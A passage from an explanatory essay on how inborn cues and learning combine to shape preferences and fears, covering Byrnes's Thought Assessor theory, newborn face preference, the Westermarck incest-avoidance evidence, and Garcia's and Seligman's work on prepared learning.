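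In Byrnes's view, each subsystem needs its own way of processing the senses. A dark shape expanding in the upper part of a mouse's view may be a diving bird, and mice seem to have a brainstem circuit that detects such shapes and makes them run. Genes could not have built this detector in the visual cortex, because experience determines which of its cells, if any, will represent expanding dark shapes. The detector therefore has to be somewhere that doesn't depend on learning, such as the superior colliculus, a visual centre in the brainstem.

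Byrnes says he would put both visual systems into an artificial brain, disagreeing with the neuroscientist David Linden, who has cited them as an example of evolution's clumsy design. The crude system can trigger reactions that are useful in every generation, while the cortex can learn patterns that genes could not specify in advance, such as the smell of one particular tree. In fruit flies, smell signals similarly go to both a learning centre and a separate region for innate responses.

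The earliest vertebrates already had simple versions of both subsystems about half a billion years ago, and Byrnes doesn't claim that either is older. This division resembles the discredited "triune brain" theory, but that theory held that evolution added layers of mammalian brain to an old reptilian core.

This arrangement makes social feelings hard to explain. In Byrnes's example from *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, an acquaintance called Rita makes a remark about politics that implies she thinks the listener is stupid. The listener's understanding of Rita, politics and English is all in the Learning Subsystem, yet the remark has to trigger a hardwired reaction in the hypothalamus or brainstem. Learning alone doesn't explain how the two get connected, because the brain needs some signal to show when a connection is correct.

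### From a spider to the word "spider"

Byrnes's solution is what he calls a Thought Assessor, a learned circuit that predicts a Steering Subsystem reaction from what the person is thinking. He gives the most detailed version, under the name "short-term predictor", in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*. Suppose, as he does, that the human brainstem has a detector for skittering spiders. The process would then go as follows:

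1. A spider runs across the floor. The detector fires, and the person tenses up.
2. A reflex turns the person's eyes and attention to the movement, so that the cortex is now representing the spider.
3. The detector's signal also reaches a Thought Assessor, which compares it with its own prediction. If the prediction was too low, the assessor strengthens its connections from the concepts that are active at that moment.
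4. Some weeks later, a friend says that there is a spider behind the person's chair. The detector has nothing to respond to, but the concept "spider" is active, so the assessor predicts the reaction. The prediction itself then sets the reaction off.

Genes only have to provide the detector, the assessor and the connections between them, all of which can have fixed positions. They don't have to specify where the brain will store its concept of a spider.

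The comparison in step 3 can take the same form as the rule for the juice carton. In a simple version, every concept has a weight w, and the prediction P is the sum of the weights of all the concepts that are active. Each active concept's weight then changes by

w ← w + α(s − P)

where s is 1 if the detector fires and 0 if it doesn't, and α is again the learning rate.

A critic quoted in the discussion of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* objected that such a process would attach fear to everything nearby, yet most people who see a spider land on an exercise bike won't become afraid of exercise bikes. Byrnes first answered that attention is narrow enough to exclude most of the surroundings. He then conceded that someone watching the spider land would also be thinking about the bike and would learn something about bikes, though usually too little to notice.

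The rule shows how this could happen. In the following made-up example, α is 0.2 and all weights start at 0.

| Event | P before | Error (s − P) | Weight of "spider" after | Weight of the other concept after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider on an exercise bike | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | Bike: 0.2 |
| Spider in a bath | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.36 | Bath: 0.16 |
| Spider in a shed | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.488 | Shed: 0.128 |
| Exercise bike, no spider | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.488 | Bike: 0.16 |

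"Spider" gains weight from every scare because it is the only concept present each time. The bike's weight comes from a single scare and shrinks whenever the person sees a bike and nothing happens. If the reaction needs a prediction of 0.4, the word "spider" can now set it off, but the bike can't. Byrnes adds that if spiders jumped out of five different exercise bikes over a few months, the person probably would become nervous around exercise bikes.

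In the theory, attention affects both what the assessor learns about and how fast it learns. Someone may be daydreaming about Taylor Swift when the spider appears, and without the reflex in step 2, the assessor would attach the fright to her. Byrnes suggests that the learning rate, α, falls to zero when a person is only imagining or remembering, so the assessor still makes predictions but doesn't change. Otherwise, every harmless thought about spiders would weaken the fear. But therapists do reduce some fears by having patients imagine what frightens them, so either α isn't always exactly zero in such cases or those patients are learning in some other way.

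The same process might extend a reaction to much more abstract things. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind neuroscience researcher, uses laughter as an example in Asterisk. In Byrnes's theory, a hardwired circuit produces laughter when a situation shows mild signs of danger but is basically safe, as when a parent tickles a baby. An assessor that learns to predict this reaction could come to respond to peekaboo, then social awkwardness, and eventually jokes.

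### Goslings that follow boots

A newly hatched goose follows its mother, but if she is absent it may follow a person, a boot or a box. Byrnes explains this with an assessor he labels MOMMY. Between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching, the gosling's optic tectum, the bird equivalent of the superior colliculus, responds to anything that looks roughly like a mother. This detector must be very crude, since boots and boxes can trigger it. Each time it fires, it trains the MOMMY assessor to respond to whatever the gosling is looking at.

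After this critical period, the Steering Subsystem always sends the assessor an error of zero. In the formula, s − P stays at 0, so the weights no longer change. The gosling now has a circuit that responds to the look of the particular mother, or boot, it imprinted on, and a fixed line carries the circuit's output to the Steering Subsystem. Genes can then make it rewarding to be near the imprinted object without specifying what the object looks like.

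It makes sense for the learning to stop, because if the crude detector kept training the assessor, any passing goose could alter the gosling's idea of its mother. There is no similar reason for a spider assessor to stop learning, since new kinds of spider and new hiding places remain worth learning about.

Byrnes offers this as practice in applying the theory, and says he feels strongly that it is plausible but hasn't read enough to know whether it is correct. In *Excerpts from my neuroscience to do list*, he says he mostly hasn't looked into the existing research on imprinting. Some of that research suggests that a detector that seems hardwired may itself depend on experience in the egg, since Gottlieb's muted mallards lost their usual preference for their own species' call.

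Predictions can also suppress a reaction. Many small children fear unfamiliar adults but are happy to see adults they know well. Byrnes suggests that a hardwired circuit produces fear by default when an adult is close, unless the assessors predict comfort or safety. If a stranger stays and plays and nothing bad happens, this trains the assessors to predict safety, and at a later visit the child can relax from the start. Byrnes doesn't feel strongly that this happens in children, but the example shows how genes could tie a reaction to the difference between friends and strangers without specifying what any friend looks like.

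### Evidence from cells and circuits

If the Steering Subsystem contains many specific rules, it should need many specialised kinds of cell. The Learning Subsystem should need only a few kinds, in very large numbers. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, argue that recent maps of the mouse brain show this pattern. To make these maps, researchers sorted millions of cells by which genes were active in them, and found thousands of types. The hypothalamus, the brainstem and other deep regions had the greatest variety. The cortex and cerebellum contain far more neurons, but different areas of each mostly repeat the same types.

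Chen and Macosko use Byrnes's terms for the two subsystems and describe the difference as a scaling law. If a region has N neurons, the number of cell types grows roughly as

number of types ∝ Nᵏ

with k below 1 in the learning regions and above 1 in the steering regions. Suppose k were 0.2 in one and 1.2 in the other. Doubling the neurons would then add about 15 percent more types in the first and about 130 percent more in the second. They compare the first case to making an artificial network larger without changing its design. This could also help explain how the human cortex grew to twice the size of a chimpanzee's in about six million years, since it mainly needed more copies of existing parts.

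These findings support the idea that genes specify the deep regions in much more detail than the cortex, but they don't show how much of that detail concerns preferences. Swallowing, for instance, requires dozens of muscles to contract in the right order and in time with breathing, so the brainstem would need many specialised cells even if it produced no rewards. A count of cell types also doesn't show whether any part of the brain works like a Thought Assessor.

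Studies of particular circuits give better evidence that innate drives are located there. Chen and Macosko cite rodent experiments in which stimulating specific groups of cells produced thirst, itch, nausea or something like the experience of isolation. Asterisk describes work from Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard on circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant. This "loneliness" makes mice seek company and interact more once they are back together. Doctors have reported sudden despair, shame and extreme generosity in patients whose midbrain or hypothalamus they stimulated, though these are individual cases.

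So some social drives seem to have their own hardwired machinery. But the symbol grounding problem is about what normally turns a circuit on, and stimulating the circuit directly bypasses that step. A mouse can probably detect another mouse by smell and touch. If so, its loneliness circuit doesn't need a learned concept of a companion. Smell and touch have a harder time explaining how a person can feel lonely in a crowded room.

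Songbirds provide closer evidence for Byrnes's proposal. A young bird memorises an adult's song and then practises it thousands of times. Marblestone explains that some of its dopamine neurons respond to whether a note comes closer to the memorised song or further from it, and that these error signals stop when the bird sings to a mate. The bird's reward therefore depends on matching a particular tutor's song, which its genes can't contain. This shows that a brain can base a reward on something it has learned, though not that it does so in the way Byrnes proposes. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of the fly's learning centre. This hints that even a tiny brain may train many separate predictors.

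### What remains untested

Byrnes calls the sensory detectors and the predictors "rock-solid in my mind", and is fairly confident about the role of attention. His specific circuits for social feelings, such as one for compassion, are more speculative. He is also unsure about much of the anatomy, and places most of the predictors somewhere in the amygdala, the lateral septum or part of the nucleus accumbens. He lists several ways the brain might switch off the predictors' learning, but doesn't know which is right.

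There is some doubt about the detectors too. *A role for the superior colliculus in the modulation of threat responsiveness* (2012), a review, reports research linking the superior colliculus in primates to the recognition of snakes and emotional faces. Byrnes isn't certain whether the calculations happen there or in a neighbouring structure, and he has criticised the methods of some of the studies.

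Marblestone is among the theory's strongest supporters, but in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, he told Dwarkesh Patel that it was "very speculative" and that it was hard to say what the next experiment should be. Byrnes proposes perhaps hundreds or thousands of assessors, and Marblestone thinks researchers would have little to guide their search for them without a much better map of the brain's connections. One clear test would be to find an assessor for a known reaction, prevent it from learning, and check whether the animal still reacts to the real thing but no longer to cues for it.

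### Does the cortex really learn from scratch?

Turner's argument and Byrnes's theory both use the hypothesis that the cortex begins without content. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, Byrnes calls this hypothesis central to his view of how the brain works. Turner considers it sufficient for his conclusion but not strictly necessary, since concepts could be inaccessible to genes for other reasons.

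Miller cites brain-imaging studies that found that genes influence structure throughout the cortex, including how much insulation its nerve fibres have. He takes these as evidence against the idea that the cortex starts out randomly wired. Byrnes replied in the discussion of *The heritability of human values* that only the local connections start out random. Genes can determine which areas connect to which, and can bias an area towards learning certain kinds of pattern. Similarly, engineers design the layers of an image-recognition network before it has learned to recognise anything.

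This answers the imaging studies, because none of them shows that the cortex contains ready-made concepts. It also weakens step 3 of Turner's argument. Byrnes accepts that most people may store the concept of death in the same part of the temporal lobe, perhaps even to within a millimetre, and doubts only that it will involve the same individual neurons. A gene that directed wiring to the right millimetre would also reach many unrelated cells, so it would be poor at singling out one idea, but it might still give a learning process a head start.

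The mice that could not taste sweetness are a more direct problem for Byrnes's view. They drank more when Peng and colleagues stimulated the sweet field of their cortex, although no sweet taste had ever reached it. If the cortex and amygdala both start with random outputs, stimulating that spot should not have made them drink more. Byrnes could count the connection as part of the large-scale wiring that he already allows, but that would mean genes can attach a liking to a patch of cortex, at least where they also determine which signals arrive there. The nerves from the tongue make that possible for sweetness, but some kind of learning still has to make the connection for Rita's remark about politics.

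## How do people come to prefer faces and to avoid sex with siblings?

Babies turn towards faces soon after birth, before they have any concept of a person. Most adults find the idea of sex with a brother or sister repellent, even though nobody can see directly that two people share genes. Researchers have proposed similar explanations for both facts, in which people inherit a response to a simple cue and experience then determines which things or people the response attaches to.

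### Three dark blobs

Researchers can test a newborn's interest in faces by moving a pattern slowly past the baby and measuring how far the baby turns its head to follow it. *Development of Attention to Faces during the First 3 Years* (2017) cites two classic experiments of this kind, by Goren and colleagues and by Johnson and colleagues, in which newborns preferred faces. The pattern can be very crude. According to *Face detection mechanisms* (2024), newborns look more at three dark blobs arranged like two eyes and a mouth, and researchers have reported a bias towards faces within minutes of birth and even in the womb.

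A useful control is the same face-like pattern upside down, which has the same brightness and amount of detail. If babies prefer the upright version, they must be responding to the arrangement of the features. But they may be responding only to the fact that a face is top-heavy, with more features in its upper half than its lower half. The difference may hardly matter for a newborn, since many of the top-heavy patterns it sees up close are probably faces.

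A more serious objection is that most of these newborns had several hours to look at people before they were tested. In *The Evolution of Social Orienting*, Rosa Salva, Farroni and colleagues (2011) studied newly hatched chicks alongside human babies, because researchers can test a chick before it has seen any face. Chicks that have never seen a face prefer face-like patterns, and so do newly hatched tortoises, which get no parental care. Learning can't explain the preference in these animals, so a few hours of learning are less likely to explain it in babies.

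In 1991, the psychologists Mark Johnson and John Morton proposed that babies come to recognize faces in two stages. First, an inborn mechanism, probably below the cortex, turns the baby's eyes towards anything laid out roughly like a face. The cortex then learns from what the baby is looking at, which is usually a real face. Genes would only have to supply the crude pattern, much as in Byrnes's account of how a gosling imprints on its mother.

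The theory fits an odd pattern in the evidence. Newborns prefer faces, but most studies using still pictures find no preference between one and three months of age. They find one again after about three and a half months. The early reflex may fade before the cortex has learned enough to replace it. But babies between one and three months are hard to test, and two studies did find a preference at that age. One of them showed two-month-olds each picture for at least 40 seconds.

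### Monkeys that had never seen a face

Two research groups have raised monkeys without letting them see faces, which would be unethical to do with children. Sugita (2008), in *Face perception in monkeys reared with no exposure to faces*, kept infant monkeys from seeing any face for 6 to 24 months. When they then saw photographs, they preferred human and monkey faces and could tell individual faces of both kinds apart. Sugita next let each monkey see only human faces or only monkey faces for a month. The monkeys soon specialized in the kind they had seen and had great difficulty regaining the ability to tell faces of the other kind apart.

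McKone, Crookes and Kanwisher (2008) counted this finding among several "striking new findings" against the view that people learn to recognise faces mainly through experience. Nine years later, a similar experiment seemed to contradict the finding.

In *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation*, Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017) raised three macaques by hand while wearing welders' masks. The monkeys had toys and furry artificial companions, and they could hear and smell other monkeys behind a curtain. The researchers compared brain scans of the three hand-raised monkeys with scans of four that had grown up among other monkeys, looking for face patches, which are areas of the temporal lobe that respond more to faces than to other objects.

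All four ordinary monkeys had clear face patches by 200 days old. The three deprived monkeys had weak, inconsistent face patches or none, although their patches for hands, bodies and scenes were normal. The monkeys also looked freely at pictures while a camera tracked their eyes. In the 19 pictures that prominently showed both faces and hands, every ordinary monkey looked more at the faces and every deprived monkey looked more at the hands. Arcaro and colleagues concluded that monkeys learn to look at faces because faces matter in their daily lives, as people's hands had for the deprived monkeys.

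They also disputed Sugita's result. The deprived monkeys had looked at faces more than at objects on average, but neither that difference nor their ability to tell faces apart was statistically significant. This weakens Sugita's evidence considerably, but it doesn't show that the preference was absent, because an experiment with few animals can easily miss a modest effect.

The two experiments also gave the monkeys different things to look at. Sugita compared faces with objects, whereas Arcaro's group compared faces with hands, which had fed the monkeys and played with them every day. A monkey could have a mild inborn interest in faces and still find hands more interesting. The species of monkey may matter too. Sugita used Japanese macaques and Arcaro's group used rhesus macaques, and *Face processing in animal models* (2024) notes that the two respond differently to the faces of other species.

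Another possibility is that Arcaro and colleagues tested too late. To avoid exposing the deprived monkeys to faces, they didn't show them pictures of faces until the monkeys were at least 90 days old. If a monkey's early preference for faces fades, as a human baby's seems to, it could have disappeared by then. *Face processing in animal models* cites research on three-week-old rhesus macaques, also raised without seeing faces, as support for a coarse early representation of faces. But timing can't explain the whole disagreement, because Sugita's monkeys were even older.

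Arcaro and colleagues anticipated this reply. They argue that if an animal's tendency to look at faces disappears without exposure to faces, it is a weak predisposition and hard to distinguish from learning. But even a weak bias could play the role Johnson and Morton proposed, since it would only have to direct the eyes to faces long enough for learning to begin.

The brain scans fit more easily with the two-stage theory, which doesn't assume that the cortex starts with a face area. The timing of the learning also seems to matter, and there may be a critical period. *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* (2024) reports that the deprived monkeys' face areas never became as strong as those of ordinary monkeys, even after they had seen faces.

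Telling faces apart doesn't require an inborn face area either. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained AlexNet, an image-recognition network, after removing every picture containing a face from its training data (*The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*). It could still distinguish faces about as well as the normally trained version, and some of its units came to respond selectively to faces, though less exclusively than in that version. Sugita's monkeys may similarly have told faces apart using what they had learned from looking at other things.

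Babies probably start with a crude bias towards looking at face-like patterns and develop most of the rest of their preference for faces through experience. None of these experiments shows that a newborn enjoys seeing a face.

### Westermarck's hypothesis

Natural selection should favour animals that avoid mating with their relatives, because the offspring of close relatives are more likely to inherit two copies of the same harmful gene variant. But it is harder to see how genes could single out a sibling than a face, since a sister may look much like anyone else and a simple pattern, such as three blobs on a card, can't represent her.

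In 1891, the Finnish anthropologist Edward Westermarck suggested that people develop a sexual aversion to anyone they lived with closely from early childhood. Through most of history those people were usually their brothers and sisters, so people could avoid sex with siblings without needing to recognise them as relatives. Westermarck also thought that this aversion gave rise to the laws and taboos against incest. Sigmund Freud held nearly the opposite view, that people naturally desire members of their family and that society needs the taboo to restrain them.

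To test Westermarck's idea, researchers need unrelated people who grew up together, preferably without being told to avoid each other. Families in northern Taiwan once created such cases through "minor" marriages, in which a family adopted a young girl, raised her alongside their son and later married the two to each other. In a "major" marriage, the bride and groom first met on their wedding day.

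The anthropologist Arthur Wolf compared the two forms of marriage, beginning with household registers in *Childhood Association and Sexual Attraction* (1970). Shor and Simchai (2009), in *Incest Avoidance, the Incest Taboo, and Social Cohesion*, summarise his findings from more than 14,000 marriages. Couples in major marriages had 25 percent more children than couples in minor marriages, who divorced two and a half times as often. The differences were larger when the girl had arrived at an early age. Wolf later reported, from more than 20,000 marriages, that women adopted early by their future husbands' families had 40 percent fewer children than women in major marriages and were three times as likely to divorce. He also collected reports of affairs from relatives and neighbours of 551 women. According to these reports, women married to a childhood companion were more than twice as likely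 to have had an affair.

The anthropologist Justine McCabe found something similar in a Lebanese village where many men married a daughter of their father's brother. These cousins often grew up almost like siblings. Their marriages produced 23 percent fewer children than other marriages and ended in divorce four times as often.

Both studies measured attraction indirectly, and adoption could have damaged a marriage in other ways. Some families treated the adopted girl harshly and favoured their son, which might well have made her resent him. Neighbours also looked down on minor marriages. The couples in both places had more than four children on average, so most of them can't have found sex with each other unbearable. Growing up together seems to have reduced their attraction but not eliminated it.

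### The kibbutz children

The Israeli kibbutzim, collective farming communities, seemed to offer a better test. Until about the 1980s, most of them raised children of the same age together in a children's house, where they ate, bathed and slept. The children saw their parents for only two to four hours a day, and nobody arranged their marriages later.

In 1971, the anthropologist Joseph Shepher reported on 2,769 married couples from 211 kibbutzim. Only 14 couples, about half of one percent, came from the same peer group, and none of these had been together throughout their first six years. Shepher inferred that children learn whom to avoid during those years. *Is There a Sensitive Period in Human Incest Avoidance?* (2011) points out that 12 of the 14 couples had shared a group only after the age of three, so the same data could support a cutoff at three.

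Fourteen such marriages is surprisingly few only if we would expect many more by chance. A peer group contained only about 15 children, and most young people met many others during military service. John Hartung reanalysed Shepher's data in 1985 and found that the marriage rate was close to that expected by chance, given the other partners available. This greatly weakens the most famous kibbutz result.

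Marriage records also don't show whom people wanted, so Shor and Simchai interviewed 60 people who had spent at least their first six years in the communal system.

| Strongest feeling reported towards peers | Share of interviewees |
|---|---|
| Strong attraction | 33.3% |
| Moderate attraction | 20% |
| Indifference | 43.3% |
| Aversion | 3.3% (two women) |

Only three interviewees said they had had consensual intercourse with a peer. Half of all the interviewees gave concern for the group's unity as a reason for not being attracted to peers or not acting on an attraction. Many women said that boys their own age had been too immature.

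These results are hard to reconcile with Westermarck's original claim, but the study was poorly suited to detecting a milder effect. The researchers counted a person as attracted if they had desired even one peer, and they didn't systematically compare attraction to peers with attraction to outsiders, though some interviewees volunteered that outsiders had attracted them more. Critics also suggested that many interviewees had grown up in a looser version of the system, with more family life. Shor and Simchai (2012) rejected that explanation because they had chosen only people who had slept in the children's house.

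In 2012, Debra Lieberman and Thalma Lobel asked 49 people who had grown up on kibbutzim to rate the idea of sex with each of their former peers. *The Westermarck Hypothesis and the Israeli Kibbutzim* (Shor, 2015) reports that men found the idea less attractive the longer they had lived with a woman, as Westermarck would predict, but that women showed the reverse. On a scale from −10 to 10, the men's average ratings in the two samples were −2.05 and −1.39. These averages fall short of disgust, and they can hide strong attraction to one person. Participants were also rating their current feelings, often decades after they had left the children's house.

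### Two cues to a sibling

Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007), in *The architecture of human kin detection*, studied ordinary families. They proposed that the brain keeps an estimate, which they call a kinship index, of how closely related each familiar person is to oneself. A higher index should make people more willing to help someone and less willing to have sex with them.

In their theory, two cues raise the index:

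- **Seeing one's mother care for the person as a newborn.** This is strong evidence of a shared mother, but only an older sibling can have it.
- **Years of living together in childhood.** This is weaker evidence, because unrelated children can share a home, but younger siblings can use it too.

Lieberman and colleagues argue that children couldn't learn from experience which cues indicate relatedness. To check whether a cue was reliable, a child would already have to know who was related to whom. The cues must therefore come from evolution, even though the people they identify differ for each child.

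The researchers surveyed more than 600 people, mostly young adults. To measure altruism, they asked how many favours participants had done for a sibling in the past month and how willing they would be to give that sibling a kidney. They also asked how disgusting participants would find sexual contact with the sibling, and how wrong they considered sex or marriage between siblings in other families. The table shows how strongly each answer correlated with years of living together, where 0 means no correlation and 1 a perfect one.

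| Answer | Without the newborn cue | With the newborn cue |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism towards the sibling | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| Moral opposition to sibling incest | 0.38 | −0.01 |
| Disgust, ranked against other acts | 0.33 | −0.10 |
| Disgust, as men rated it | 0.24 | −0.18 |

A correlation of 0.41 means that the years spent together account for about 17 percent of the differences in altruism. Among people who had not seen their mother with the newborn sibling, years together predicted both altruism and aversion to sex with the sibling. Those who had seen this showed more altruism and moral opposition to sibling sex on average, and the years together no longer made much difference. The researchers estimate that it takes 14 to 18 years of living together to match the effect of having seen one's mother with the baby.

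Among older siblings, the newborn cue predicted altruism with a correlation of 0.32, which fell to 0.22 after the researchers controlled for years together. The correlation between years together and altruism fell much further, from 0.24 to 0.04, after they controlled for the newborn cue. Other checks also supported the theory. Years spent with an opposite-sex sibling predicted moral opposition to incest, but years with a same-sex sibling didn't. Years together also didn't predict how generous people considered themselves in general.

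Some participants had stepsiblings or adoptive siblings, whom they knew to be unrelated. In the 22 pairs where such a sibling was older, altruism still rose with years together (0.38), and so did men's disgust in 16 pairs (0.47). Lieberman and colleagues conclude that the cue overrides what people believe. That may be true of sexual aversion, but their results are less clear for altruism. Among people with older siblings, the belief that a sibling was a full, half or step relation predicted altruism better than years together did, after controlling for the other factor in each case.

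Two other problems make the evidence less decisive than the table suggests. The researchers inferred the newborn cue when participants said they had lived with the sibling since the sibling's birth and were sure they shared a mother, but nobody checked what the participants had seen. People with the cue may also have differed less in how long they lived with their sibling, which would weaken any correlation with that length of time.

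Later results are mixed. *Sibling Relations in Patchwork Families* (2020) found that living together mattered more to sibling relationships than genetic relatedness did. *Fitness Costs Predict Emotional, Moral, and Attitudinal Inbreeding Aversion* (2016) found, in a small sample, that living with a same-sex sibling predicted aversion to incest but living with an opposite-sex sibling didn't, which is roughly the reverse of the 2007 finding.

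### Could people simply learn the taboo?

Shor and Simchai offer a cultural explanation. People grow up hearing that sex between siblings is wrong, and they also see that a failed romance would be very awkward in a small group they can't leave. On this view, families and kibbutz peer groups discourage sex for some of the same reasons. Several earlier researchers reported that kibbutz adults disapproved of romance within the peer group. One of Shor and Simchai's interviewees felt as if children with a classmate would be born disabled, an idea very unlikely to have come from sharing a dormitory.

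The best evidence for this explanation comes from Lieberman and Lobel's own survey. Participants gave sex between a brother and sister an average rating of 3.76 and sex between two kibbutz classmates 8.86, on a scale from 1 (most wrong) to 10 (least wrong). Yet the participants had spent far more of their childhood with their classmates than with their siblings. Lieberman and Lobel suspected that people exaggerate their disgust at sibling incest to seem normal. That could account for some of the gap, but a taboo is a simpler explanation for it.

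Maternal care might also explain part of the gap. Kibbutz children never saw their mothers look after their classmates as newborns, so they lacked the stronger of the two cues about their classmates. But they also had relatively few chances to see their mothers with a new brother or sister. Shor mentions, as speculation, that they may have noticed traces of breastfeeding on their mothers, perhaps by smell.

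A taboo less easily explains the cases in Taiwan and Lebanon, where families encouraged or forced the marriages that turned out badly. The anthropologist Dwight Read argues that a taboo could still explain the Taiwanese case. Parents there raised the two children as brother and sister and told them otherwise only around the time of the marriage, so the wedding required them to break a taboo they had already learned. This is a good objection, but it doesn't obviously apply to the Lebanese cousins.

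A general rule against incest also doesn't explain why feelings would vary with years of living together. Years together still predicted aversion after Lieberman and colleagues allowed for whether participants considered a sibling full, half or step. This counts against the idea that the taboo covers a stepbrother who arrived at two more fully than one who arrived at fifteen because people see only the first as a real brother. A taboo against sex also doesn't explain willingness to donate a kidney to a sibling, though ordinary affection could, since people tend to grow fond of those they live with.

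Both explanations are probably partly right. Growing up together seems to reduce sexual attraction somewhat, while much of the disgust people express at the idea of incest may come from the taboo. Westermarck's second claim, that the aversion produced the taboo, is still largely untested.

### When the cue misleads

If people respond to cues rather than to relatedness itself, they should make errors in both directions. The Taiwanese couples and the stepsiblings made one error, treating unrelated people they grew up with somewhat like siblings. The opposite error should occur when siblings grow up apart and meet as adults, because neither cue would be present to reduce their attraction. Similarly, a newborn will follow three blobs on a card, and the monkeys that had never seen a face became most interested in hands.

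Even when the cues are accurate, any aversion they produce can fail to prevent sexual contact between siblings. *Characteristics and risk factors for sibling incest* (2024) notes that siblings commit sexual abuse within families more often than fathers or stepfathers do, and that young offenders often target younger siblings. An older brother will often have seen his mother care for the younger child, so he should have had the stronger cue. Opportunity or other problems in the offender's life may have outweighed any aversion in these cases.

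The sibling cue is also harder to build than the face cue. A circuit below the cortex could detect three dark blobs, but to notice that its mother is caring for a newborn, a child must already recognise her, and no gene specifies what she looks like. Lieberman and colleagues describe what such a system would compute, but not how a brain would compute it. Children may first learn to recognise their mother from simpler signals, such as her smell, voice and touch, and the brain may then use that recognition as a cue for identifying siblings.

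## Why are some likes and fears learned much faster than others?

In the learning rule from the juice example, the learning rate α doesn't depend on what the cue is or what follows it. It would be the same if a tone replaced the picture of the carton and an electric shock replaced the juice. Until the 1960s, many psychologists thought animals learned this way. According to a Macmillan textbook, Gregory Kimble wrote in 1956 that an animal could learn to make almost any response to any stimulus it could perceive. If that were true, a child should learn to fear flowers as easily as snakes.

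### Bright, noisy water

The psychologist John Garcia first noticed a problem with this idea while studying how low doses of radiation affect rats. Domjan (2015), in *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*, explains that the radiation seemed to do little except make the rats drink less, and only in the radiation chamber. The chamber had plastic bottles and the home cages had glass ones, so Garcia and his colleagues suspected the rats were avoiding a slight taste of plastic. When they put saccharin in the chamber's water, the rats drank much less of it.

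In 1966, Garcia and Robert Koelling tested which cues rats connect with which kinds of harm. Each time a rat licked a spout, it got saccharin-sweetened water and set off a light and a noise. The researchers then made some rats sick, with radiation or a lithium injection, and gave others a shock to the feet. After several rounds, they tested the taste separately from the light and noise.

| What had followed drinking | Sweet water | Bright, noisy water |
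|---|---|---|
| Illness | Rats avoided it | Rats did not avoid it |
| Shock | Rats did not avoid it | Rats avoided it |

Only a difference in how easily rats link particular cues to particular outcomes can explain the results, so α in the learning rule has to depend on the pair. If tastes were just easier to notice than lights and noises, the shocked rats should have avoided the sweet water too. If illness were just a worse punishment than shock, the sick rats should have avoided both cues at least as strongly as the shocked rats did.

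Several journals rejected the paper. Garcia (1981) recalled that some reviewers thought the experiment had too many treatments and others thought it had too few. He and his colleagues repeated it with food pellets that varied in size and taste, and the rats again connected taste with illness and size with shock.

The critics made one good point, that neither experiment had a control group. Illness might make rats temporarily wary of any unusual taste, and a shock might make them wary of any light or noise, whether or not it had been paired with the illness or shock. Domjan and Van Miller found that both effects exist but don't last long. Shocked rats avoided unfamiliar lights and noises when tested immediately, but not five minutes later. Sick rats avoided a new taste 35 minutes after the injection, but not six hours after.

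Miller and Domjan then ran a version of the experiment that excluded these effects. Each rat was given one cue, either a light or the taste of saccharin, followed by either illness or a shock. The next day it got the other punishment, so that every rat had experienced both. In a test several days later, the rats almost completely stopped drinking if the taste had preceded illness or the light had preceded a shock. Rats given the other two combinations showed no sign of learning.

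Adult rats might have learned from ordinary meals that tastes predict stomach trouble better than lights do, so Gemberling and Domjan tested one-day-old pups. The pups' eyes and ears were still closed, so the researchers used the feel of cardboard instead of a light. Illness made the pups avoid the taste but not the cardboard, and a shock did the reverse. The pups could have learned something in the womb, but it's hard to see what would have taught them that skin sensations go with shocks.

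The effect therefore seems to be real, though the evidence for it is surprisingly limited. Domjan counts about three thousand published papers on taste aversion, but fewer than a dozen that include all four combinations of cue and punishment. He and his colleagues wrote five of those.

### The sauce and the stomach flu

The psychologist Martin Seligman had a similar experience in the same year. He ate steak with sauce béarnaise, then a favourite food, and started vomiting about six hours later (Seligman, 1980, *This Week's Citation Classic*). Afterwards the sauce tasted foul to him. He still disliked it thirteen years later, even though he had found out that a stomach flu was going around and knew the sauce hadn't made him ill.

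Seligman thought this violated several assumptions of standard learning theory. Laboratory animals rarely connected events that were hours apart, and they normally lost a learned response once the cue stopped predicting anything. He had also learned selectively, since neither the steak nor the white plates came to disgust him. A bias towards connecting tastes with illness would explain why the plates didn't disgust him, but not why he still liked the steak.

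In a 1970 paper, Martin Seligman proposed that animals are more "prepared" to learn some associations than others. Simply Psychology's *Biological Preparedness* explains that preparedness is measured by how much training an animal needs. Evolution has biased animals towards prepared associations, which they can learn in as little as one trial. Unprepared associations take many trials, and evolution has made contraprepared ones especially hard to learn.

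Suppose α is 0.8 for a taste followed by illness and 0.05 for a light followed by illness. A single bad meal would move the value of the taste 80 percent of the way to its final level. The light would need 32 pairings to get that far, and few animals get sick that many times after seeing the same light. A difference in learning speed could therefore look like an inability to learn. This simple version doesn't explain how an animal connects events six hours apart. That seems to be a separate ability, because the one-day-old pups formed no aversion if the illness began even half an hour after the taste.

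Seligman applied the idea to phobias in *Phobias and Preparedness* (1971). He pointed out that people develop phobias of a limited range of things, often after one experience, and that these fears are hard to get rid of. Many people fear snakes, spiders and heights, but few fear electrical outlets, which are probably at least as likely to hurt them.

### Monkeys that watched other monkeys

Early tests of this idea measured how much people sweated when they saw pictures that researchers had paired with electric shocks. Responses to snakes and spiders often took longer to fade than responses to flowers and mushrooms, but some researchers could not replicate the difference. *Conditional stimulus choices affect fear learning* also describes support for preparedness as varying between studies. Even a consistent difference would be hard to interpret, because almost every adult has heard that snakes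 are dangerous.

In *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys*, Cook and Mineka (1989) avoided this problem by using laboratory-raised monkeys that had never seen a snake or a flower. Wild-born monkeys are usually terrified of snakes. Most laboratory-raised monkeys are not, but earlier experiments had shown that they quickly become afraid if they watch a wild-born monkey react to a snake.

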